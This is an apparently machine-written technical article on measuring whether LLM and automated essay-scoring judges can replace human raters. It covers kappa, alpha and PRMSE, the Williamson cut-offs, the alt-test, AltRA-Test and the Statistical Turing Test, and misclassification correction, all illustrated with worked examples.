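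A statistical test that finds no difference can mislead in the same way. In the Gap experiment, pairs of employees who had to follow a fixed procedure for using AI scored about five points lower than pairs who worked as they liked. The judge scored both groups higher than human raters did. The difference in overscoring between the groups was not statistically significant, so Farach and colleagues concluded that it did not distort their result. But if the gaps between judge and human scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, then with 15 documents per group, the difference in overscoring would be uncertain by about 3 points either way, more than half of the reported effect.

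Document length may also have distorted the comparison, because the judge's scores rose with length (a correlation of 0.65) and the pairs who worked freely wrote 740 words on average, compared with 454. Some of the link between length and score may be deserved, because longer plans can contain more good ideas. Adjusting for length reduced the effect from about 5.0 points to 3.3.

To support a claim that a judge is as good as a person, researchers need to decide beforehand how large a gap they would tolerate and then rule out anything larger. Non-inferiority tests are designed for this purpose.

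### Researchers who rate the answers themselves

Small teams often do the human ratings themselves. Four of the five annotators in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* co-wrote the paper, and Im and a colleague from the same company labelled the 120 customer-service conversations.

Authors who act as raters understand the task and usually take care over it, but they make agreement look better than other raters would. After discussing what "helpful" should mean, they may share an interpretation that isn't in the instructions. If they also wrote the judge's prompt, it reflects that interpretation too. They know which result would help the paper. They also may not belong to the target group, and a researcher's opinion of career advice is a weak substitute for a job seeker's.

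The audit included one outside annotator, who agreed with the authors at least as well as they agreed with each other. This is some evidence that the authors weren't relying on an understanding of the scale that only they shared, but one outsider can't represent the people who ask chatbots for advice.

Im took more precautions. Neither annotator saw the automated verdicts, and the colleague had no part in designing the study. Im published both annotators' original labels and repeated the analysis using only the labels they had agreed on before discussion. The main results held. That subset contained ten of the 11 forbidden changes, and the original judge had passed all ten.

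Im was also testing a simple automatic rule that checks whether a task called for a database change and whether one happened. The annotators could see whether a change had happened and had to decide whether it should have. The remaining weakness is that an annotator who knew the rule, as Im did from writing it, could often guess its result.

Im's study also gives a reason to report agreement from before the raters confer. At first, the two annotators agreed in 65% of conversations on whether the agent had followed company policy. They met to settle the criteria, then labelled the conversations again separately. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was still only 0.31, because both annotators now marked more conversations as compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

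A small team can avoid most of these problems with little effort. Its members can rate a few dozen items to find unclear instructions, then get the ratings used in the analysis from two or three people in the target group who don't know what result the team hopes for.

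## Agreement cut-offs in automated essay scoring

Long before language models existed, testing organisations had to decide when a computer's score could replace a person's. Ellis Page, an American education researcher, published "The imminence of grading essays by computer" in 1966, and the industry later settled on a few numerical limits for approving an automated scorer, or engine. Unlike the judges in earlier sections, most of these engines are trained on answers that people have already scored, often with a separate model for each question.

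### The Williamson framework

The best-known limits come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. All three worked at ETS, the US organisation that runs the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. One of their limits uses the standardised mean difference, which expresses mean bias in standard deviations:

standardised mean difference = (engine's average score − human average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

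| Check | Limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic-weighted kappa between engine and person | At least 0.70 | The engine should explain about half of the variation in human scores |
| Loss compared with human-human kappa | At most 0.10 | An engine at 0.70 should not pass where people reach 0.90 |
| Standardised mean difference | At most 0.15 either way | The engine should not be generally harsh or lenient |
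| Standardised mean difference within a subgroup | At most 0.10 either way | The engine should not be harsh or lenient towards one group of test takers |

The "half" comes from squaring a correlation, since 0.70² = 0.49, as Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*. Quadratic-weighted kappa is lower than the correlation if the two sets of scores have different averages or spreads, so a cut-off of 0.70 is slightly stricter for kappa than for the correlation. The other limits are judgments about how much difference is tolerable.

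Subgroups need their own check because an engine can match human raters on average and still score some groups too low and others too high. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, report notable differences between automated and human scores for some demographic groups on the GRE.

The framework also calls for evidence that agreement statistics cannot provide, such as evidence on whether the engine suits the test's purpose and whether its scores relate sensibly to other measures of ability. Williamson and his colleagues wrote their guidelines for engines that complement human scorers in high-stakes tests, which is less demanding than replacing them.

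### High kappa, wrong average

Suppose a person and an engine score the same 100 essays from 1 to 5. The engine matches the person's score on 75 essays and scores the other 25 one point higher.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays with this score from the person | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Of these, essays the engine scores one point higher | 3 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Essays with this score from the engine | 7 | 18 | 35 | 23 | 17 |

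The quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.90, well above 0.70. If two people reach 0.85 on the same essays, the engine passes the second check too. But the engine's average score is 3.25 and the person's is 3.00, with a standard deviation of about 1.12, so the standardised mean difference is 0.22, which is too large for the engine to pass. If the pass mark is 4, 30 of the writers pass on the person's scores and 40 pass on the engine's.

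This bias barely lowers kappa because kappa is calculated from squared differences between scores, and 0.25 squared is only about 0.06. Subtracting 0.25 from every engine score would raise kappa only from 0.90 to 0.93.

Passing the mean-difference check doesn't guarantee a correct acceptance share either. The judge GPT-OSS-120B gave an acceptance share 17 percentage points too high in the worker survey, but it would easily pass the check with a standardised mean difference of 0.06. An evaluator who wants to publish an acceptance share needs a separate limit on the error in that share.

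### How testing programmes use the limits

The GRE has used its engine, e-rater, cautiously, as a check on human scores. If e-rater's score differs from the person's, a second person scores the essay. Otherwise, the first person's score stands. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes this "check score" model.

Texas relies on its engine much more. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million written answers in the state's reading and writing tests. The engine scored every answer, and its score was final for about 72%. People also scored the other 28%, and their scores counted instead of the engine's. This group included a random sample of about 10%, answers with unusual features, and answers with low-confidence engine scores.

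The agency applied Williamson's limits of 0.10 and 0.15, and allowed exact agreement to fall by at most 5.25 percentage points. It had no figure for agreement between humans on the final essay scores, which are usually the sum of two people's ratings, so it used the 0.70 minimum for those.

| Random sample | Human-human | Engine and final human score |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, exact agreement | 84.8% | 87.1% |
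| Short answers, quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Essays, exact agreement | | 49% to 61% |
| Essays, quadratic-weighted kappa | | 0.81 to 0.92 |

All 24 questions passed. The short-answer comparison slightly favours the engine, because an expert had settled any disagreement between two raters before the engine's score was compared with the result. The essay figures also show that kappa can be high even when many individual scores differ. For the ideas in fourth-grade essays, scored from 0 to 6, kappa was 0.87, but the engine matched the human score only 49% of the time and was more than one point away 11% of the time.

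The agency repeated the checks for male and female students, for Black, Latino and White students, and for students who were poor or still learning English. Nearly every question passed for every group. These checks compare the engine's scores with human scores for the same group, so they can't detect a bias the engine learned from its human raters.

### Landis and Koch's labels and Krippendorff's thresholds

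Researchers outside education more often cite two older conventions. In one, from 1977, Richard Landis and Gary Koch labelled ranges of kappa: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. They introduced the labels to discuss one example, in which neurologists had diagnosed patients with suspected multiple sclerosis, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary".

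Klaus Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data only if alpha is at least 0.80, and to draw only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80. The thresholds come from a reporting policy that he and his colleagues adopted for a study of television violence in the 1960s. Krippendorff argued that the standard should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be, and he didn't present these thresholds as universal.

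| Value | Landis and Koch, for kappa | Krippendorff, for alpha | Williamson, for quadratic-weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Moderate | Too low to use | Fail |
| 0.65 | Substantial | Too low to use | Fail |
| 0.75 | Substantial | Tentative conclusions only | Pass |
| 0.85 | Almost perfect | Reliable | Pass |

A researcher whose result is 0.65 can therefore call it "substantial" or unusable, depending on which convention they cite. The rows aren't strictly comparable, since the three statistics usually give different values for the same ratings. The two older conventions also concern agreement between people and weren't meant to decide whether a machine could replace a person.

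### Spread and stakes

A single kappa cut-off is stricter for some sets of essays than for others, partly because kappa, like the correlations described earlier, falls when scores are closer together. In the Texas results for the ideas in third-grade essays, kappa was 0.87 in the random sample and 0.69 among the low-confidence essays, just under the 0.70 floor. The engine made larger errors on the low-confidence essays, but the human scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.20 instead of 1.59. The published averages and spreads imply that the engine's errors on these essays would have given a kappa of about 0.82 if the scores had varied as much as in the random sample, so most of the drop comes from the narrower spread of scores.

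The consequences of an error matter as well. An engine with a kappa of 0.72 might be acceptable for giving pupils feedback on a practice essay but not for deciding who graduates. Errors matter more near a boundary between performance levels. Since December 2025, Texas has automatically rescored essays when a student is within one raw point of the next level (Texas Education Agency, 2026).

The effect of an engine's errors also depends on how much of the final result it scores. Casabianca and colleagues took real scores from 11,532 pupils on an English test and made the engine's scores for one question progressively worse. With one of the worst versions, 97.3% of pupils received the same performance level as under human scoring on the full 32-question test, but only 90.5% did on a shortened 16-question test. In most of the AI tests described earlier, a judge supplies the entire score, so no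 other questions reduce the effect of its mistakes.

### Measuring error against a true score

Noisy human scores are also a poor target because they limit the correlation any engine can reach, as in the worker survey. If two people's scores correlate at 0.49, an engine's scores can correlate with one person's scores at no more than 0.70.

Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, used simulated scores for 10,000 answers to compare one engine with pairs of raters of varying quality. The engine's correlation with a pair's average score was 0.86 when the raters were consistent and 0.69 when they weren't. Even after subtracting human-human agreement, the engine's advantage over people still varied by pair, from 0.05 to 0.30.

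They recommend the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, or PRMSE, which estimates how well an engine predicts the true score. "True" here means the average that an answer would receive from an unlimited number of raters:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between engine and person − rater error variance) ÷ (variance of human scores − rater error variance)

Rater error variance measures how much people's scores for an answer differ from its true score. Researchers estimate it from answers that two people have scored. PRMSE is 1 for an engine that predicts perfectly and 0 for one that does no better than giving every answer the average score. This invented example compares one engine's scores for the same answers with scores from either consistent or inconsistent raters. The kappas are calculated assuming that the engine's scores are as spread out as the best possible predictions.

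| | Consistent raters | Inconsistent raters |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true scores | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Rater error variance | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Variance of human scores | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Average squared gap between engine and person | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa with one person | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| PRMSE | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The engine meets the 0.70 cut-off for kappa with the first raters but not with the second, even though its scores are the same. PRMSE is 0.80 with both, calculated as 1 − (0.44 − 0.30) ÷ 0.70 for the first raters and 1 − (0.84 − 0.70) ÷ 0.70 for the second. In Loukina and colleagues' simulation, PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82 regardless of the raters' quality, close to the correct value of 0.80.

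To estimate PRMSE, Loukina and colleagues recommend having two people score at least 1,000 randomly chosen answers, or perhaps 500 if the raters correlate above 0.65. With only 100 double-scored answers and inconsistent raters, some of their estimates were around 1.6, although a true PRMSE can't exceed 1. PRMSE also assumes that raters' errors are random. If most raters reward long essays too generously, the true score includes that bias, and an engine that shares it will look accurate.

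Casabianca and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum PRMSE of 0.70, with other evidence needed below that. From 0.70 to about 0.95, they let the decision depend on the stakes and the engine's share of the total score. Their results show that PRMSE alone isn't enough to judge an engine's scores. Two altered versions of the scores, one too lenient on average and the other too spread out, had nearly the same PRMSE (0.66 and 0.68). On the shortened test, the lenient version gave 92.2% of pupils the same performance level as human scoring did, compared with 98.7% for the other version.

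They also mention a question with a kappa of 0.86 and a PRMSE of only 0.25, as a sign that the two statistics can conflict. But if both came from the same set of scores, with nearly equal averages, a kappa of 0.86 would require a PRMSE of at least 0.43. The two figures probably come from different answers or from differently scaled scores, so this case is weak evidence against kappa.

Evaluators who prefer to keep kappa can adjust the target instead. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculates two reference values for an engine that is compared with the average of two people's scores:

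highest possible kappa ≈ √(reliability of the average)

kappa of an engine as accurate as one person ≈ √(reliability of one person's score × reliability of the average)

In one of Uto's simulations, two human raters had a kappa of 0.68. An engine that always gave the true score reached 0.89, and one with as much error as a single human rater would reach an estimated 0.75. An engine at 0.72 would therefore meet both of Williamson's kappa limits but be less accurate than a single human rater.

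### Language models as scorers

Language models can score answers from a rubric alone, without thousands of scored examples. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, Rubin and Grissom (2026) tested this on answers from aspiring school principals in Tennessee about how they would hire teachers. They had 188 written answers, averaging 49 words, and 124 interview answers, averaging 253. Trained raters scored the answers for features such as the strength of reasoning, on a scale of up to five points, and whether the respondent prioritized academic achievement.

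Six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and the cheaper Amazon Nova Lite, then scored the same features. The researchers gave each model three kinds of prompt: the rubric alone, the rubric with scored examples, and the rubric with examples and step-by-step reasons for their scores. They set aside a quarter of the answers for developing the prompts and ran each model several times to see how much its scores varied.

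Rubin and Grissom report strong alignment between the models and the trained scorers. Scores varied less with more capable models and more detailed prompts. The four best models returned complete scores in the right format and range about 99% of the time, and Nova Lite did so 93% of the time, though a score can meet those requirements and still be wrong.

After the researchers set aside a quarter of the answers, about 141 written and 93 interview answers remained for the test. A correlation of 0.75 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.83 with 93 answers and 0.67 to 0.81 with 141. Both intervals include values below 0.70, so if a model scored 0.75 in a study of this size, researchers couldn't tell whether its true correlation was above a cut-off of 0.70.

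## Statistical tests for replacing a human rater

A fixed cut-off such as 0.70 does not account for how well people do the same job. An evaluator can instead test whether an automated judge could replace one human rater without making the ratings noticeably worse. Researchers have published at least three statistical tests for this since 2025. They all need several human ratings per item, so they cannot be used on the worker survey, which has only one.

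### Non-inferiority margins

An ordinary significance test looks for evidence of a difference, but as the Gap experiment showed, failing to find any is only weak evidence that there is none. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the judge is worse than a person by more than a set amount, called the margin, and the judge passes only if the data rule this out. Medical researchers use the same approach to check that a cheaper or gentler treatment is nearly as effective as the standard one.

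Suppose the test allows a loss of up to 5 percentage points of agreement, and the judge agrees with people 2 points less often than they agree with one another. If the estimate is uncertain by 2 points, the true loss is at most about 4 points and the judge passes. If it is uncertain by 6 points, the loss could be 8 points and the judge fails. A judge can therefore fail because it is poor or because the sample is small.

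### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed the alternative annotator test, or alt-test. It needs at least three people who have rated many of the same items, and it has five steps:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same rating as the judge, and the share who gave the same rating as the person left out. For numerical scores, use the typical distance from the other raters' scores.
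3. Count the items on which the person matched the others better than the judge did, and subtract the items on which the judge matched them better. As a share of all items, this is the person's lead.
4. Test whether the lead is smaller than the margin. If it is, the judge "wins" against that person.
5. Repeat this for every rater. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

A judge can therefore "win" while doing slightly worse than the person. Calderon and colleagues justify this by the judge's lower cost. They suggest a margin of 0.10 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.20 for experts. With a margin of 0.15, a judge can win if the person's lead is reliably below 15 items per 100.

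### Three advisers and a judge

The housing charity can run this test because its three advisers all rated the same 240 drafts. Suppose they were unanimous on 168 drafts and split two to one on the other 72, which gives the 80% average agreement between pairs of advisers. The judge's ratings differed from all three advisers' on 22 of the unanimous drafts and matched the majority's on 44 of the split ones.

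On most drafts, the judge and the adviser left out tie. If the judge and all three advisers agree, both match the other two advisers. If the other two disagree, any verdict matches exactly one of them. The adviser left out does better only on the 22 drafts where the judge disagreed with all three advisers, and the judge does better only where it agreed with the other two and that adviser did not.

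| | Adviser A | Adviser B | Adviser C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts on which this adviser was outvoted | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Drafts on which the judge did better | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Drafts on which the adviser did better | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Adviser's lead, in percentage points | 5.8 | 3.3 | 0 |
| p-value with a margin of 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| Does the judge win? | No | Yes | Yes |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the judge if the adviser's true lead were 10 points. Adviser A's value of 0.033 would usually count as significant. But testing three advisers gives the judge three chances to win by luck, so the alt-test applies a stricter limit, 0.027 here, and the judge does not win against Adviser A. It wins against the other two, which is enough to pass. With a margin of 0.15 it would win against all three, and with 0.05 against none.

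The judge passes the alt-test even though its acceptance share is 13 percentage points too high. It contradicted all three advisers on 22 drafts, and the result would be the same whether, on 20 of those, it accepted letters that none of them would send or rejected letters that they would all send. The test ignores the direction of errors, so passing it doesn't justify using a judge to estimate a share.

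To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues recommend using the share of items on which a judge does at least as well as the rater left out, averaged over raters. The charity's judge averages 91%, but most of those drafts are ties, and the advisers did at least as well as the judge on 97%, 94% and 91% of drafts.

Lopsided human ratings can also help a weak judge pass the alt-test. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, passed for consistency. Yet across all four qualities rated in SummEval, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. The other models gave the top score only about 30% of the time and did much worse on consistency. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare ratings more weight in such cases.

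### The margin decides many results

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten rating tasks. On nine of the tasks, at least one model passed with some prompt. They also varied the margin for four of the models. Nearly every model passed on nearly every task when the margin was above 0.30, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. The recommended margins lie between these values, where a small change can reverse the result.

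The recommended margin is widest for experts because their time is expensive and their ratings are reliable, so a judge that replaces doctors is allowed to fall further behind them than one that replaces crowdworkers. But mistakes are often most harmful in work that needs experts. Calderon and colleagues say that the choice of margin can also take the consequences of mistakes into account. For medical advice, this could justify a much smaller margin.

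MT-Bench was the only one of the ten tasks on which no model passed, even with the expert margin of 0.20. The data included only three experts, who rated about 82 comparisons each, and most comparisons had just two ratings. A good judge could easily fail with so few ratings, so this result need not contradict the earlier finding that GPT-4 agreed with MT-Bench's experts slightly more than they agreed with one another.

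Results also differed between criteria within a task. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour-related features, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. An evaluator who tests all criteria together could miss such a weakness.

### AltRA-Test

The alt-test compares the judge with named individuals, so each person must rate a substantial number of items. Many studies can't meet this condition. Crowdworkers may rate a few items and leave, and some published datasets don't record who gave which rating. Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test for these cases. It needs at least three human ratings per item, but they can come from different people each time:

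1. Draw items at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original sample.
2. For each one, draw three of its human ratings at random. These form the human panel.
3. Make a copy of the panel and replace one of its three ratings, chosen at random, with the judge's. This is the mixed panel.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha across all items for both kinds of panel.
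5. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if the fall in alpha is smaller than the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin depends on how much people disagree:

margin = c × (3 ÷ panel size) × (1 − human alpha)

The constant c, 0.1 by default, is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the evaluator will accept in a panel of three. If human alpha is 0.50, the margin is 0.1 × 1 × 0.50 = 0.05. The mixed panel's alpha must then exceed 0.45 by enough to allow for chance.

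With a panel of three, this default allows the judge to disagree with people up to 15% more often than they disagree with one another, provided it uses each rating about as often as they do. The panel contains three pairs of ratings, and the judge is in two of them, so disagreement in those two pairs must rise by 15% to raise the average by 10%.

The charity's advisers disagree with one another on 20% of drafts, which puts the limit for the judge at 23%. The judge disagrees with an adviser on 23.1% of drafts, and its leniency lowers alpha further. Replacing one adviser with the judge would lower alpha from 0.59 to 0.53, which is more than the margin of 0.04, so the judge fails AltRA-Test. The same ratings pass the alt-test with a margin of 0.10 or 0.15.

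A similar calculation suggests that OpenAI's GDPval judge would narrowly fail. Professionals disagreed with one another by 29.2% on GDPval's measure, so the limit is 33.6%, and the judge disagreed with them by 34.3%. The calculation assumes that the judge and the professionals gave wins, ties and losses in similar proportions. The judge would narrowly pass if c were raised to 0.12. HealthBench's judge can't be tested this way on 94% of items, because only two physicians gave verdicts on them.

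Omar and colleagues chose 0.1 using simulations in which they knew the right rating for every item. They created judges that were more or less accurate than the simulated people. With 200 items, the more accurate judges passed 98% of the time and the less accurate ones about 1%. With 100 items, the more accurate judges passed 88% of the time. With 200 items but only two possible ratings, they passed 82% of the time, so studies that record only "accept" or "reject" need larger samples.

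### How often do judges pass?

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every kind of data, which left 201 model-dataset pairs. With the default prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, the judge passed in 71 pairs (35%). With whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best, it passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because every extra attempt on the same items is another chance to pass by luck.

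The results depended more on the task than on the model. All 11 models that gave restaurant reviews star ratings passed. On four datasets, no model passed with the default prompt. In one of these, raters judged how lonely the writer of a text felt. The human raters' alpha was 0.90, but the mixed panel's alpha never exceeded 0.69 with any model or prompt.

One dataset of small photographs had known correct labels, so the researchers could check whether the judges that passed the test were accurate. They tried 45 judges, each a combination of model and prompt. Eight of the nine judges that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works for recognising objects, but it doesn't show whether the test works for open-ended work.

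About 100 items were often enough. Judges that passed with 300 items needed an average of about 115 to pass. This average excludes judges that failed with 300 items, so it doesn't show how often a judge that passes with 100 items would fail with more.

On the nine datasets that suited both tests, AltRA-Test and the alt-test gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases. AltRA-Test passed 44 judges and the alt-test passed 42, but often not the same ones. Cohen's kappa between the two tests was only about 0.44. On a dataset about detecting irony, AltRA-Test passed nine judges and the alt-test passed none. These ratings have no answer key, so nobody knows which test was right. Evaluators should therefore choose both the test and the margin in advance.

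### When people barely agree

AltRA-Test's margin grows as human agreement falls, to give judges a fair chance on subjective tasks. But because the margin is a fixed proportion of human disagreement, it can be a large share of human agreement when that agreement is low. If human alpha is 0.80, the default margin is 0.02, or 2.5% of alpha. If human alpha is 0.20, the margin is 0.08, or 40% of alpha.

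When human raters agree even less, a judge that gives random ratings can pass the test. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, such a judge never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed 6% to 12% of the time when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62% to 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05. They recommend using the test only if human alpha is at least 0.2.

Several of their own datasets fall short of this. Human ratings of synthetic speech quality had an alpha of 0.05, and all seven models tested on that dataset passed with their best prompts. These passes count towards the 95 but mean only that replacing one nearly random rating with another changes little.

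The alt-test is usually harder to pass when raters are inconsistent, because it is harder to show whether the judge or the human rater matches the other raters better. The exception is a task with many possible ratings, where the judge and the human rater often both fail to match anyone, and the resulting ties make the test easier to pass. Calderon and colleagues also warn that researchers could deliberately recruit weak raters to make a judge look good. They ask researchers to report agreement among the human raters with every result, and to use a margin of 0.10 or less when that agreement is low.

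### The Statistical Turing Test

Jiaman He and colleagues proposed the Statistical Turing Test in 2025 to check whether a judge is indistinguishable from a human rater. As Omar and colleagues describe it, the test replaces all of one person's ratings with the judge's, repeats this for each person, and compares the average alpha of these mixed panels with the alpha of the all-human panel. The judge passes this equivalence test only if alpha neither falls nor rises by more than the margin, so a judge that makes the panel too consistent also fails.

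The evaluator calculates the margin from two separate groups of human raters who have scored the same items, multiplying the difference between the groups' alphas by a chosen factor. This requires at least four raters per item. The original paper doesn't recommend a value for the factor.

Only one of Omar and colleagues' 20 datasets met these conditions. In it, 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers ran all the tests on the same 11 judges, using each judge's best prompt.

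| Test | What the judge has to show | Judges that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-test, margin of 0.10 | It is nearly as good as at least half of the raters | 9 of 11 |
| AltRA-Test, c = 0.1 | Alpha does not fall by more than the margin | 4 of 11 |
| Statistical Turing Test without the upper limit | Alpha does not fall by more than the margin | 3 of 11 |
| Statistical Turing Test | Alpha neither falls nor rises by more than the margin | 2 of 11 |

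An evaluator who wants one dependable score per answer has little reason to reject a judge for being more consistent than people, but a researcher studying how opinions differ has a reason to, because such a judge may hide minority views. But proving equivalence takes much more data. Omar and colleagues built an equivalence version of AltRA-Test and tried it on simulated judges that were exactly as accurate as the people. Only 7% passed with 100 items, and 52% with 300.

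If the raters' backgrounds are known, an evaluator can instead run AltRA-Test separately for each group. Four judges passed the test on the chatbot conversations when the researchers treated all 123 raters as one group. When they split the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latino raters, and one of them also failed in two other groups. All the failures were narrow, and some could be due to chance because each judge was tested 13 times.

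### Replacing one rater or the whole panel

Calderon and colleagues write that if an LLM judge passes their test, "researchers can confidently rely on the LLM's annotations for their work". That claim is stronger than the test supports. All three tests compare the judge with one person, or substitute it for one person while the others stay, but evaluators usually want a judge to replace the whole panel.

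The difference matters because the majority of a panel can outvote a member who makes a mistake. In the earlier example, five experts were each right 90% of the time, and their majority was right 99% of the time. A judge that is also right 90% of the time is a fair replacement for any one of them. But if it replaces all five, the error rate rises from about 1% to 10%. Running the judge five times would help little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

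In a study of automated essay scoring, *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) tested replacing one rater and replacing two. They used 631 answers by German students of economics, medicine and related subjects, which two to five trained raters had marked. There were 103 criteria, including an overall score for each of eight tasks. To protect the students' data, the researchers used 15 models as judges that they could run on their own computers.

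For 89 of the 103 criteria in the main study, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace a rater without lowering alpha. Further experiments with one of the tasks raised this number to 91. For 90 criteria, at least one combination passed the alt-test with a margin of 0.15.

These are best-case results. The researchers tried about 50 combinations per task in the main study and replaced each of three to five raters in turn, so most criteria had at least about 150 chances to succeed. Only 14.6% of all replacements avoided lowering alpha. Success was also easier when the replaced rater often disagreed with the others. Human agreement was often poor, with an alpha of at least 0.667 on only 37 of the 103 criteria.

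Alpha did not fall on 93 criteria when Baumartz and colleagues replaced two raters with models, compared with 89 when they replaced one. This increase doesn't show that replacing more people is safer, because the models tended to agree with one another more than people did. Adding a second model can therefore raise alpha even if both models disagree with the remaining people.

In an invented example, two people disagree on 20% of answers, a judge and a person on 26%, and two judges on 6%. Each person and each judge accepts half of the answers.

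| Panel | Average disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 20% | 0.60 |
| Two people and one judge | 24% | 0.52 |
| One person and two judges | 19% | 0.61 |
| Three judges | 6% | 0.88 |

The first judge lowers alpha by 0.08, twice the default margin in AltRA-Test. The second raises it above the level for three people, and a panel with no people has the highest alpha. But the judges are no closer to human opinion in the last row than in the second. Alpha therefore can't show whether an evaluator could do without people, because it would increasingly measure agreement among the judges as they replace people. Baumartz and colleagues conclude that their models cannot replace all the raters and that people still need to check the scores.

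A pass does support a smaller saving of the advisers' time. If the charity wanted three verdicts on each of its 3,000 drafts, a judge that had passed could supply one of the three. The advisers would then need 500 hours instead of 750, and at least two people would still read every draft.

### Does a pass carry over to newer AI models?

These tests treat the rated items as a random sample of everything the judge will score. Answers from an AI model released later are not part of that sample, and they may be longer and more polished, or contain mistakes that are harder to spot. In GDPval, the judge agreed with professionals most on the weakest models' work, so a pass based on older models' answers could overstate how well the judge agrees with professionals on newer ones. Calderon and colleagues used fixed collections of items, as did Omar and colleagues, so their experiments don't show how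 long a pass remains valid.

A new version of the judge also needs its own test, even if the answers being scored stay the same. In the essay study, the best combination of model and prompt varied by criterion, so there is little reason to assume that a new version will behave like the one that passed.

Repeating AltRA-Test with 100 new answers takes 300 human ratings. The charity's advisers would spend 25 hours on these at five minutes per draft. GDPval comparisons take over an hour each, so the same number would take more than 300 hours for each new model.

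## Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A judge that fails a replacement test can still save human work. The judge scores every answer, people rate a random sample of them, and the evaluator uses those ratings to correct the judge's overall result. The housing charity could do this with the ratings it has, since its judge can score all 3,000 drafts and its advisers have rated 240. The correction improves estimates for the whole set, such as the share of acceptable drafts, but it doesn't show which of the unrated drafts the judge got wrong.

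### Working back from the judge's errors

A judge's acceptance share consists of the good answers it accepts and the bad answers it lets through:

judge's share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

The "true share" is the share that people would accept. Solving for it gives:

true share = (judge's share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 accepts 70% of answers, the true share of good answers is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. In a set of 100 answers with 60 good ones, the judge would accept 54 of the good answers and 16 of the 40 bad ones, for a total of 70, which matches the 70% acceptance rate.

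Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges and shows that whether the raw score is too high or too low depends on the quality of the answers. The judge in the example overstates the true share when that share is below 80% and understates it when it is above. It also halves the differences between AI models, so a true gap of ten points appears as five.

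The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other numbers, so the correction is nearly useless for a poor judge.

Lee and colleagues give an example where about 200 human ratings produce an interval less than ten percentage points wide. But the judge in that example accepts 30% of answers and has a specificity of 0.7, so the corrected share is 0%, and the interval is narrow partly because it can't go below zero. For the judge that accepts 70%, 200 randomly chosen ratings would give a margin of about 11 points either way. Using the same 200 ratings without the judge would give a margin of about 7 points, so correcting a mediocre judge this way can be worse than ignoring it.

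### When error rates differ between AI models

The formula's main attraction is that an evaluator can reuse old ratings for a new AI model, even one that is much better or worse. Suppose people accept 80% of an old model's answers and 40% of a new model's. The judge in the example would accept 80% of the old model's answers and 60% of the new model's. Its bias on the old model is zero, so subtracting that bias would leave the new model's share at 60%. The formula gives the correct share of 40%.

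This works only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models. In the next example, model B's mistakes are harder to spot, so the judge's specificity is lower for B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 60% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Judge's share | 70% | 75% |
| Share corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 70% |

The judge wrongly puts B five points ahead, and the correction increases B's false lead to ten.

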